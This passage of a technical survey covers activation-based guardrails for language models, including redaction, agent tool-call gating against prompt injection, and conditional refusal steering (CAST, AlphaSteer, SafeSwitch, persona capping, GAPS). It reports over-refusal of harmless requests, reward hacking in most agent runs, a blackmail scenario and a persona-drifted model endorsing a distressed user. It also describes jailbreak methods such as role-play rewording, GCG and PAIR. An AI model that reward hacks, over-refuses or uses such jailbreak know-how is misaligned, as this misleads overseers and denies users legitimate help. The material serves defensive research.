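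This message tells the user that the stop was deliberate, not a technical fault, and whether the text already written is usable. Instructions that break off after step three could be dangerous to follow, in which case the reply should warn against using them. The alternative at the end matters most to users with a legitimate purpose, who otherwise have to guess which part of the request caused the stop.

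The reply can name the broad category, which helps an honest user, but it shouldn't name the exact condition, such as an instruction to click a link, because an attacker would then know what to leave out. The operator can log the exact condition for handling complaints. Replies also need to differ by rule. A person who has written about suicide needs a crisis line and a kind sentence, and a notice about a policy violation could harm them.

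The operator also has to decide what to keep in the conversation history for the next turn. If the unfinished phishing message stays there, the user can type "go on" and the model may continue it. Replacing the message with the scripted reply makes this harder and gives the model a record of what happened. Without that record, if the user asks why the model stopped, it will probably make up a reason.

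GAVEL, the rule-based system described earlier, can keep a list of detected elements for a whole conversation. Unless the operator clears that list after a stop, the same rule will fire again at the start of the next answer, whatever the user asks.

### Redaction with HiddenGuard

HiddenGuard, Mei and colleagues' redaction system, avoids the problem of exchange-level labels by labeling every token. The researchers collected harmful answers from models without safety training. OpenAI's GPT-4o first marked the harmful stretches, then the team refined the marks and converted them into token labels.

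Most tokens are harmless and easy to classify, so they could dominate training. To prevent this, the team multiplies each token's penalty by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the detector gives to the correct label. If γ is 2, a token at q = 0.95 keeps 0.25% of its penalty, while one at q = 0.3 keeps 49%.

The system has two parts. The activator, a small add-on network, scores all the text so far. If that score passes a threshold, the system enters redaction mode, and a second network, the router, scores the new token. The user sees "[REDACTED]" in place of the token only if both scores pass their thresholds. Mei and colleagues report an F1 of 0.86 for the full system, 0.65 without the activator and 0.77 without the router.

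The system hides the redacted token from the user but adds the original to the model's context, so the redaction doesn't affect what the model writes next. This keeps the remaining text coherent, but the model still writes the harmful content in full, and later sentences can refer back to it. If the router hides a chemical's name but misses a later description of its color and smell, a reader may be able to identify the chemical.

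The router's formula scores each token using the hidden states of several tokens before and after it. But the generation procedure in the same 2024 preprint scores each token as soon as the model chooses it, when the later tokens don't exist yet. A live system would have to hold back a few tokens or score without the later context, and the choice could affect accuracy.

Mei and colleagues tested HiddenGuard on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The activator was right at least 99.97% of the time. The router's F1 was above 0.90 on all three models under the looser of two scoring criteria. Under the stricter one, it was 0.88 on Llama-2-7B and 0.86 on Llama-3-8B. The preprint gives 0.85 for Mistral-7B, which must be a mistake, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, which are listed as 0.93 and 0.87. Those values imply an F1 of 0.90.

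Harmful requests from HarmBench, whether sent directly or through automated attacks, succeeded 12% to 40% of the time against the ordinary Llama-3-8B and 1% to 7% of the time with HiddenGuard. On Mistral-7B with HiddenGuard, direct requests succeeded 15% of the time, more often than any of the four automated attacks. This is odd, and it suggests that a guardrail that stops elaborate attacks won't necessarily stop simple ones.

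The effect on ordinary ability was small. Llama-3-8B had the largest drop among the three models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, falling from 41.0 to 39.6. The abstract of the version Mei and colleagues published at the ACL 2026 conference describes redaction "without loss in capability", which is a little stronger than the preprint's numbers support.

How well redaction protects against misuse depends on what the reader already knows. Any fraudster can fill the gap in "Your account is locked. [REDACTED] within 24 hours to restore access," but a missing reagent or temperature in a chemical procedure is much harder to replace. Redaction therefore suits rare facts better than persuasive writing. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it measures whether the right tokens were removed.

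### Withholding an agent's tool call

An agent is a model that uses tools by writing commands, such as to send an email or delete a file, which the surrounding software carries out. A command has no effect until it is complete, so the system can hold it and score it as a whole. The delay hardly matters because the user isn't waiting to read the command word by word. If the detector fires, the software can refuse to run the command, ask a person for approval, or end the task. If the software only returns an error, the agent may try to reach the same result another way.

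Google's *AASE* (2026) includes a method for this called Agent Action Gating. It targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Its detectors caught all 262 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of such injections, on each of seven models. But the lowest AUC among the models was 0.88, which means some harmless cases scored above some attacks. On that model, a threshold low enough to catch every attack also flags some harmless cases. The abstract doesn't give the false positive rate.

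*AASE* also covers harmful content and company policies. Its detector for harmful content detected 88% of cases, compared with 50% for the text classifier Llama Guard 3. It took 19 to 92 milliseconds, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3 took 306. The method trains its detectors on contrasting pairs to keep topic and writing style from influencing detection. The abstract reports only detection results and doesn't describe any tool call that the system withheld or what an agent did afterwards.

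To withhold the right calls, a detector must respond to what the agent is about to do, but a detector can score well without doing this. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of reading a model's internal state on three model families, including one in a scenario where the model could use a tool for blackmail. They report that none of the three methods worked as a warning of a coming harmful action. The post *Rogue AI Agents and the Call for White Box Monitoring* describes classifiers that score the risk of a tool call just before the agent makes it, using features that include signals for passwords and account access. An agent that resets a password at its owner's request would presumably produce similar signals.

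Agents can also reward hack, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the work, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found a difference-of-means direction for reward hacking from simple, artificial code examples. Goodfire reports that the resulting detectors generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that another language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

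Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts at three benchmarks by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Its broad definition includes copying a remembered solution when the model was told to solve the problem independently. Pausing every such attempt would interrupt at least half of all runs, so a practical rule would have to separate serious cases from minor ones. Goodfire describes pausing runs as a possible use that it is still researching, and its reported results cover only detection.

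It may be feasible to pause an answer early. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* finds that signals of reward hacking often appear near the start of a model's reasoning and persist, although the timing differs between models. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes how Goodfire later used a detector to penalize cheating, though it did so during training. The company gave models math puzzles along with a file of answers they were not supposed to open. These models were about 1/300th the size of the largest current systems.

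## How can a guardrail steer the model into refusing only the flagged requests?

Steering toward refusal lets the model decline in its own words, but applying a refusal direction to every request makes it decline harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a steered model that, when asked to name two countries that use the euro, replied that it was "not able to provide information about your request". Another model in the paper, Hermes 2 Pro, refused 1% of harmless requests without steering and 92% with it.

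The obvious remedy is to steer only when a detector flags the request. This works against disguised requests only if the activations still show signs that the request is harmful when the model is about to comply.

### Registering harm without refusing

Liu, He and colleagues report in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026) that detectors often still recognize harmful prompts after rewording has stopped the model from refusing them. They trained a detector on each layer of several open models, then reworded harmful prompts, for example as role-play. Rewording that changed the framing cut the models' refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of detectors in the middle layers by only 6%.

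Liu and colleagues also compared a model's activations on harmful prompts it refused with its activations on versions reworded to get an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the two sets of activations remained fairly similar through the middle of the network and diverged sharply after layer 25. They conclude that late layers override a safety signal that is still present in earlier layers.

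Liu and colleagues claim only that the detectors find features correlated with harmful prompts, and their results don't establish that the model recognizes malicious intent. The detectors were trained on 1,000 prompts based on sexually explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. In Qwen3-4B, they already separated the two kinds of prompt well at the first layer, where the network has done little to combine words into meanings, so vocabulary may explain part of their success. The correlation is enough for a guardrail if it also holds for the prompts the guardrail receives in use.

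Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations in two dimensions and drew one boundary between harmful and harmless requests and another between refused and answered ones. In the deeper layers, the boundaries were nearly at right angles. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what an activation contains, but the result suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are largely separate in the model. A guardrail can then use the model's recognition of harm to trigger a refusal.

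### CAST, a switch for the refusal direction

Conditional steering toward refusal began with CAST, a method developed by Lee, Padhi and colleagues. It uses two vectors at each layer. The behavior vector v is the refusal direction, and the condition vector c represents the kind of request that should trigger refusal.

To find v, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") or a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the activations on the opening words. To find c, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, paired each with a random harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset, and averaged the activations over each whole prompt. In both cases, they then subtracted the overall average and took the first principal component.

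CAST then measures how closely the activation h lines up with c. It projects h onto c and takes the cosine similarity between h and the projection, which works out as

|h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the length of h is 5 and the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Doubling h leaves the score unchanged, so CAST responds to direction and not to size. The formula also discards the sign, and h = (−3, 4) scores 0.6 as well. An activation that points away from c can therefore look the same as one that points toward it.

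Harmful prompts sometimes score lower than other prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro they do so at layer 7, so CAST steers when the score there falls *below* 0.048. The researchers therefore run a grid search over the first half of the layers, trying combinations of layer, threshold and comparison ("above" or "below") on the training prompts and keeping the one with the highest F1. They choose the layers to steer and the strength α by hand. For Hermes 2 Pro, they steer layers 15 and 17 to 24, out of 32, at a strength of 1.7. These settings don't carry over to other models. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr, a model of similar size.

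In use, CAST works as follows:

1. While the prompt goes through the network, compute the score at the chosen layer.
2. Compare it with the threshold.
3. If the condition holds, add αv at the steered layers for every token of the answer.
4. If not, decode normally.

CAST checks the prompt once, before the model starts answering, so a later change in the detector's output can't interrupt a refusal. For the same reason, it can't intervene when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

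An operator can join several conditions with "or", as in "refuse if the request is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion", and each condition can use its own layer. Reversing a comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a category, which would suit an assistant meant only for health questions. The reversed comparison also worked on topics that the researchers hadn't used to build the vectors, such as gambling and malware. It worked less well when the permitted category was close in meaning to the others. For instance, restricting a model to legal questions was less effective than restricting it to hate speech.

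Subtracting v instead of adding it removes refusals. Lee and colleagues found that rules for adding refusals become less effective when combined with rules for removing them.

### How selective is the switch?

The researchers tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. These are the percentages that each model refused:

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
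|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| OLMo 7B | 53 | 93 | 86 | 5 | 90 | 6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26 | 99 | 83 | 2 | 99 | 3 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |

On average, CAST raised the refusal rate from 44% to 84% for harmful prompts and from 1.8% to 3.6% for harmless ones. It even worked on NeuralDaredevil, whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse.

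CAST can fail to refuse a harmful prompt because the detector misses it or because steering doesn't produce a refusal. Hermes 2 Pro refused 98% of harmful prompts when always steered but 83% with CAST, so most of its misses come from the detector. Danube refused only 77% even when always steered, so the refusal direction often failed. A guardrail that stops the answer or substitutes a scripted reply has only the first problem, because it doesn't rely on steering.

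The test was also easy. The harmful training prompts were variations on SORRY-Bench prompts, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, so the test closely resembled the training data. Alpaca's instructions, such as naming the continent where Tunisia lies, are very different from requests for insults or crime plans. The refusal counts are rough, too. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labeled it as one or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "illegal", "harm" and "consequences", so a helpful answer about the consequences of a war would count as a refusal.

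CAST did much worse in a comparison in *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025). With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B all scored 0% on two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K. Without steering, the models had solved 79% to 96% of the GSM8K problems. Sheng and colleagues think the math problems wrongly triggered CAST's condition for detecting malicious prompts.

The condition did not trigger on every request, though. The three models still answered 76% to 94% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which only sound dangerous (for example, how to kill a Python process), at most six percentage points below their usual rates. False alarms may not fully explain the zeros. When the team added its own refusal direction to every request, Llama still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems, so the direction or strength used for CAST was probably also more damaging.

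Sheng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and Lee and colleagues warn that CAST is highly sensitive to its settings. But in the retest described earlier, GAVEL's researchers also found that a threshold fired on most harmless dialogues. The low false positive rates in the table therefore apply to requests like those in Alpaca. An operator who expects math, code or long dialogues should include them among the harmless examples in the grid search.

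### AlphaSteer, a push that vanishes on harmless requests

AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' method, has no switch. It computes the push from the activation itself:

h ← h + λΔh

Here λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. The aim is to find a Δ that makes Δh close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction r for malicious ones.

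Let H_b be a table whose columns are the activations of many harmless prompts. The first requirement is

ΔH_b = 0

This holds when every row of Δ is at right angles to every harmless activation. The vectors that meet this condition form the left null space of H_b.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and harmless requests produce activations such as (4, 0) and (2, 0), where the second number is always zero. Any matrix that ignores the first number then satisfies the requirement. If a malicious request produces (3, 2) and the refusal direction is r = (−2, 4), a suitable choice is

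Δ(h₁, h₂) = (−h₂, 2h₂)

This turns (3, 2) into (−2, 4), the full refusal direction, and turns (4, 0) into (0, 0). An ambiguous request at (3, 0.5) gets (−0.5, 1), a quarter of that direction's full strength. But a harmless request of an unfamiliar kind might produce (4, 2) and be steered at full strength, because the guarantee covers only activations like those in H_b.

With thousands of numbers, the team builds Δ in two steps. It first computes a projection matrix P, which removes from an activation everything that lies along the directions harmless prompts use. Since PH_b = 0, any matrix of the form Δ = MP leaves harmless activations alone, whatever M is. The team then chooses M to make

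‖MPH_m − R‖ + η‖MP‖

as small as possible. The columns of H_m are activations from malicious prompts, every column of R is a copy of r, and η penalizes large matrices to prevent overfitting. This problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training. Fitting took 90 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20 minutes for refusal training on the same data.

Real harmless activations have some component along every direction, so the researchers treat the 60% of directions where those activations are smallest as empty. The push on a harmless request is therefore small but not zero, and a large enough λ could still make it large enough to matter.

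H_b came from about 14,000 harmless prompts and H_m from 2,000 malicious ones. The test applied seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to 100 harmful questions. None of the seven appeared in the training data. Llama's average refusal rate rose from 48% to 92%, Qwen's from 21% to 97% and Gemma's from 25% to 98%. The lowest refusal rate was 63%, for Llama on requests written in code.

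The models lost little of their usefulness. Their average score over four tests of ordinary ability, including XSTest and the two math sets, changed by +0.2 points for Llama, −1.7 for Qwen and −1.4 for Gemma. The 900 math problems in H_b don't seem to be the main reason AlphaSteer avoided CAST's failure. When the team removed them, the largest drop on either math test was four points. Math activations apparently lie mostly within directions covered by other harmless prompts.

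The steering strength, λ, needs careful tuning. On one type of attack that scrambles the text of the request, the steered model refused none of the requests at λ = 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5, the value used for Llama. AlphaSteer has no explicit threshold, but a small change in λ can have much the same effect as moving one. The largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues say that AlphaSteer's effectiveness on larger models and on reasoning models is unknown.

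### SafeSwitch, a detector paired with a refusal module

SafeSwitch, from Han, Qian and colleagues, asks whether the request is harmful and also whether the model is about to comply. It uses a small neural network to estimate each probability and multiplies the two:

p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

With a threshold of 0.5, the system intervenes if a request for a phishing message scores 0.9 for harm and 0.8 for compliance, because the product is 0.72. If the compliance score is only 0.2, the product is 0.18 and the system does nothing, since the model will probably refuse anyway.

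SafeSwitch steers the model without editing its activations. The model normally multiplies its final activation h by a matrix T to get scores for the next token. SafeSwitch adds a second matrix, the refusal head T_R, so the scores come from (T + T_R)h instead of Th. The researchers trained T_R on refusals with explanations that GPT-4 had written, so it raises the scores of words that belong in such refusals.

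This raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals that explained the problem and offered suggestions from 33% to 70%. TheSORRY-Bench share of harmful requests that the model answered also fell, from 58% to 7%. For three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that share fell from 72–81% to 8–11%.

SafeSwitch was less successful with harmless requests that look harmful. On a test of such requests, where higher scores mean fewer mistaken refusals, Llama's score fell from 73.5 to 62.5 and Ministral-8B's from 79 to 55.5. With the refusal head always on, the scores fell to 36.5 and 2, so the detector prevented most of the drop but far from all of it. False alarms included factual questions about historical events and questions about violent games or crime films. The detector also tended to miss harmful requests hidden among harmless ones.

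How well the refusal head works also depends on its training examples. The 7% figure comes from a head trained on requests from both SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, the study's other safety benchmark. With a head trained only on TrustLLM, Llama answered 30% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The 30% figure, still about half the original rate, is a better guide to how the method might perform on unfamiliar requests.

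### Circuit breakers, a disruption built into the weights

Circuit breakers, a 2024 method, use training to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers. The disruption becomes part of the model's weights, so nothing has to detect a harmful request while the model runs.

Circuit breakers are simple to deploy and hard to leave out by accident. Anyone who downloads the altered model gets the protection with it, whereas CAST and AlphaSteer work only if the person running the model installs them. But circuit breakers are as hard to adjust as refusal training, since any change means training again.

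In Sheng and colleagues' comparison, models with circuit breakers refused 70% to 87% of jailbreaks on average, but their ordinary abilities suffered. Gemma's average score on the four tests fell from 64 to 58, Llama's from 67 to 44 and Qwen's from 78 to 34. The paper proposes a competing method and uses circuit breakers as a baseline, and circuit breakers trained with more care might do less damage. Still, the results show that building the protection into the weights doesn't by itself confine its effects to harmful requests.

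### Where the detector should read

Steering can affect the token that triggered it only if the detector reads a layer below the steered ones. CAST's settings for harmful requests follow this order in all seven models. In Danube, for example, the detector reads layer 15 and the steering begins at layer 17.

Detectors often work better at deeper layers. Among detectors that read the end of the prompt, Han and colleagues found that those at the last few layers did best. But steering has to come after detection, so a deeper detector leaves fewer layers to steer. SafeSwitch avoids this tradeoff because its refusal head acts after the last layer, so its detector can read any layer.

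AlphaSteer reads and pushes at the same layer, and repeats this at several layers in a row. It fits each layer's matrix independently, but every matrix after the first receives activations that earlier pushes have changed. This hardly matters for harmless requests, because the earlier pushes are close to zero, but for malicious requests the total effect may differ from the sum of the planned pushes. This is another reason to choose λ by testing the whole system.

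### When steering changes what the detector sees

Steering can change a detector's scores even when the detector sits below the steered layers, because it still reads the tokens that the model writes under steering. Suppose the detector scores every token and the system steers only while the score is above 1. A request for a phishing message scores 2, so steering begins and the model writes "I can't help with". Those words look harmless, so the score drops to 0.5 and steering stops. The model may then go on to write the phishing message. That would raise the score and restart steering, so the answer could alternate between refusing and complying.

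In Han and colleagues' experiments, the detector for harmful requests became much less accurate after the model had written a few tokens, while the detector for compliance became more accurate. The researchers think the answer adds noise to a judgment about the prompt but gives direct evidence of what the model is doing. SafeSwitch therefore scores the request before the answer begins and scores compliance three tokens into it. The experiments used ordinary answers, so they don't show how much a steered refusal would change the scores.

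CAST prevents the alternation by steering until the end of the answer, but a single false alarm then affects the whole answer. A compromise is to turn steering on when the score rises above 1 and off only when it falls below 0. In the example, steering would stay on when the score dropped to 0.5. If the score later fell to −1 and stayed there, the model could return to normal. But a long, polite refusal might also bring the score that low, so an operator could require steering to last at least until the refusal ends.

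Steering also makes the detector's logged scores harder to interpret. A falling score may mean that the model has abandoned the harmful task, or only that it has begun with an apology. Keeping the score from before steering preserves the evidence for why the guardrail acted, and checking the finished text separately can show whether the model refused.

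## Can a concept be suppressed while the answer continues, and what happens to fluency?

Steering toward refusal ends the user's task. An operator may instead want the model to finish the task and leave out the unwanted concept. For example, in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-32B, an open model, to play a business owner who evades taxes, then asked it how to reduce overhead costs. The unsteered model recommended shell companies in places like the Cayman Islands. When the researchers steered it toward its usual assistant persona, it suggested negotiating better contracts with suppliers.

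### Subtracting, removing and capping

Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4) and the unwanted concept has the direction v = (1, 0), which has length 1. The product h·v = 3 then measures how much of the concept is present. There are three common ways to lower it, and the last two columns show what each does to activations that contain little or none of the concept:

| Operation | Formula | (3, 4) | (0.5, 4) | (−2, 4) |
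|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5v | h − 5v | (−2, 4) | (−4.5, 4) | (−7, 4) |
| Remove the component | h − (h·v)v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Cap it at 1 | h − max(h·v − 1, 0)v | (1, 4) | (0.5, 4) | (−2, 4) |

Subtraction overshoots here because it takes away 5 when only 3 was present, and it moves harmless activations just as far. Removal takes away exactly what is there, but it leaves zero, which may not be the normal value. If harmless texts average 2 along v, removal pushes all of them below normal. It also raises the activation at −2 to zero, which moves it toward the concept.

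Capping changes an activation only when it passes a limit, and then moves it back just to that limit. The drawbacks are that some of the concept remains and that someone has to find a suitable limit.

All three methods leave the second number unchanged in this example, but they can still weaken other concepts. If formality has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the original activation scores 5 for formality. The score falls to 2 after subtraction, 3.2 after removal and 3.8 after capping. Real activations hold thousands of overlapping concepts, so a large change along one concept's direction disturbs many other concepts.

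### Capping a persona

Lu and colleagues call the direction in the tax example the Assistant Axis. It runs from role-playing to the model's ordinary behavior. They had each model answer 240 questions as itself and in each of 275 roles, such as a bard, a hermit or a ghost. The axis is the average activation for the ordinary answers minus the average for the role-played ones.

A low value along this axis is the unwanted one, so the researchers use a floor instead of a ceiling:

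h ← h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v

where τ is the floor. This is conditional steering without a separate detector, because the value along the axis determines both whether to push and how hard.

Capping a single layer did little. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so later layers can restore what an earlier cap removed. This may be why the researchers had to cap several layers at once. The best ranges they found were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

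On 1,100 prompts that combined a persona-based jailbreak with a question, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, leaving about 40% of them. Scores on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing settings on these same measures, so the results probably overstate the method's performance a little.

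The floor, set at the 25th percentile of values from a dataset made up mostly of role-playing, is close to the average for the model's ordinary answers. If ordinary values spread evenly around that average, about half of them are below the floor, and capping raises those too. The steady benchmark scores therefore suggest that small pushes do little harm, but not that capping leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

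Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations in which a model had gradually drifted away from its usual persona. In one, Llama-3.3-70B eventually endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified signs of distress and gently suggested contact with other people. These are single cases with simulated users, and the researchers don't claim the capped replies are the best way to handle such a crisis.

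*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary answers in some language average below the English floor, the cap routinely intervenes in normal conversations in that language.

### GAPS, a push on selected numbers

A steering vector usually changes every number in the activation. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, that is 2,560 numbers per token. *GAPS* proposes a method of the same name that changes only some of them. The method adds two tests to an existing form of conditional steering, either CAST, which turns steering on or off, or DSAS, which steers more strongly as a detector's score rises.

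The researchers run the first test once, in advance. For each number, they compute the AUC for telling texts with the unwanted concept from texts without it, where 0.5 again means no better than guessing. With 700 texts of each kind, they keep only the numbers whose AUC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

The second test runs at every token. For each number, GAPS fits one bell curve to its values in unwanted texts and another to its values in wanted texts. It steers the number only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. Suppose the unwanted curve has a mean of 3, the wanted curve has a mean of 0, and both have the same width, so the boundary is at 1.5. If steering adds −3 to this number, a value of 2 becomes −1, while a value of 1 doesn't change. GAPS can still overshoot, because a value of 1.6 drops to −1.4, whereas a cap at 1.5 would lower it by only 0.1.

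The tests cover eight combinations of two models, two gates and two tasks. In one task, the models wrote ten continuations for each of 500 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and a classifier counted the toxic ones. In the other, the models had to avoid one of seven everyday concepts, such as football, babies or clouds, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each text referred to it.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers set a limit on the damage. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 5% on Wikipedia sentences. The average probability that the model gave to the right answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, could fall by at most 3%. These are the best results within those limits, with mentions given as a share of the unsteered rate:

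| Model and gate | Toxic, gate alone | Toxic, with GAPS | Mentions, gate alone | Mentions, with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, CAST | 3.70% | 2.14% | 65% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B, DSAS | 3.52% | 0.48% | 68% | 53% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, CAST | 3.56% | 2.12% | 67% | 61% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DSAS | 4.06% | 2.32% | 66% | 59% |

Without steering, both models produced toxic continuations about 6.5% of the time. In the best case, GAPS cut toxic continuations from 326 in 5,000 to 24, compared with 176 for DSAS alone. GAPS was much less successful with everyday concepts, which the models still mentioned at least about half as often as before. An operator who needs a concept to disappear completely can't rely on steering within this budget.

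The best figure is also slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the strength for each method that did best on the evaluation itself and tuned the first test's cutoff on the same combination that gave 0.48%. Other cutoffs gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, still far below 3.52%.

### Strength, layer and number of tokens

Stronger steering costs more, and the cost can rise abruptly. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this by amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 6, then held one refusal feature at a fixed value c while the model wrote. Because they add back whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, the operation works out as

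h ← h + (c − z)d

where z is the feature's current value and d is its direction. This is ordinary steering with a variable strength. On a harmless prompt, where the refusal feature is inactive and z is 0, the push is at its full strength.

These are the results in percent. The multi-turn attacks approach a harmful request gradually over up to ten turns, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems:

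| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58 | 6 | 56 | 69 | 83 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 70 | 18 | 29 | 68 | 84 |
| Feature held at 10 | 91 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 70 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96 | 68 | 33 | 36 | 36 |

Refusals don't explain the lower benchmark scores, since the researchers found none among the steered model's benchmark answers. On MMLU, the model had become much more likely to choose answer C. Running the autoencoder without changing any feature lowered the MMLU score by about two points and didn't lower the GSM8K score, so most of the damage must come from the steering itself. Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, could lower scores even further, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja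 Turtles.

The plain safety instruction stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than either steering setting and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, but it was less effective against single harmful requests.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the decline looked more abrupt. Holding one refusal feature at 1.5 left the GSM8K score at 81%, slightly above normal, but the score fell to 61% at 2.5 and 7% at 3. A plausible reason is that a large enough intervention produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training.

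The strength an operator needs depends on the attack. GCG attacks append a computer-generated string of characters to keep the model from refusing. Holding two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini at a value of only 4 cut these attacks' success rate from 54% to 13%, while the model lost three points on MMLU and none on GSM8K. In PAIR attacks, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Holding the main feature at 4 lowered their success rate only from 91% to 87%. Lowering it to 10% required a value of 12, which ruins the model's math.

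The choice of layer matters because every layer above it computes from the altered activation. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 because their autoencoder was most accurate there, not because steering did the least harm. Lu and colleagues compared depths and got the best results with middle to late layers. The two studies differ in too many other ways, including model size and type of steering, to show that depth explains the difference in harm. In tests of GAPS, the methods ranked in the same order at layers 15 and 18, but those layers are too close together to establish the effect of depth.

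The number of steered tokens matters because each one becomes part of the text that the model continues. If steering spoils 1% of tokens, a one-letter answer has a 99% chance of being unspoiled, but a 200-token solution to a math problem has a 13% chance of containing no spoiled token. This may be why math scores collapsed before multiple-choice scores. When Llama scored 7% on GSM8K, it still scored 53% on MMLU. The higher risk of errors in longer steered passages is also a reason to stop steering once the danger has passed, if the detector can identify that point.

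### A good detector can be a poor steering direction

It would be convenient to use a detector's own direction for steering, but the two tasks place different demands on a direction. Suppose activations combine c units of an unwanted concept with n units of formality:

h = c(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

The detector w = (1, −1) is perfect because w·h = c at any level of formality. If the concept has strength c = 3 and formality is n = 4, then h = (c + n, n) = (7, 4). Removing the concept should leave (4, 4), but removing the component along w gives (5.5, 5.5). The detector then reads zero, but formality has risen from 4 to 5.5.

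The detector subtracts the second number to cancel out formality, but the concept doesn't affect that number. To suppress the concept, we have to steer along (1, 0), the direction in which the concept changes the activation. That direction makes a worse detector because it scores (7, 4) as 7, which mixes the concept with formality. If formality is equally common in both groups of example texts, the difference of means recovers (1, 0). DSAS and CAST likewise use one direction to decide when to steer and another to steer.

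Experiments also show that a feature can be active during refusals without causing them. To find their refusal feature, O'Brien and colleagues listed the 52 features that were active while Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then amplified each one on a sample of 250 prompts. Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the harmful prompts. Only 13 of the 52 features raised that rate, and only eight raised it by more than six percentage points. Amplifying the philosophy feature, which was also on the list, lowered the rate to 34%.

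*GAPS* uses one test to find the numbers in the model's activations that can reveal the concept, and a second to check whether a number is showing it now. Used alone, the second test did better in seven of the eight combinations. In both concept-removal experiments on Gemma, steering only the most informative numbers left more mentions of the concept than steering all the numbers.

Operators should therefore test a steering direction by checking what the model writes. A zero reading from a detector after steering is weak evidence that the concept has been suppressed, particularly if the steering was along that detector's own direction.

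### PatchBench and collateral damage

Benchmarks like MMLU show whether steering has damaged a model in general. They are less informative about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where a guardrail is most likely to go wrong. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) counts new refusals of such requests as collateral damage.

They began with 27,870 prompts from existing jailbreak datasets and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates and unclear cases. They then ran these on eight open models and selected, for each model, 50 prompts to which it had given a harmful and usable answer.

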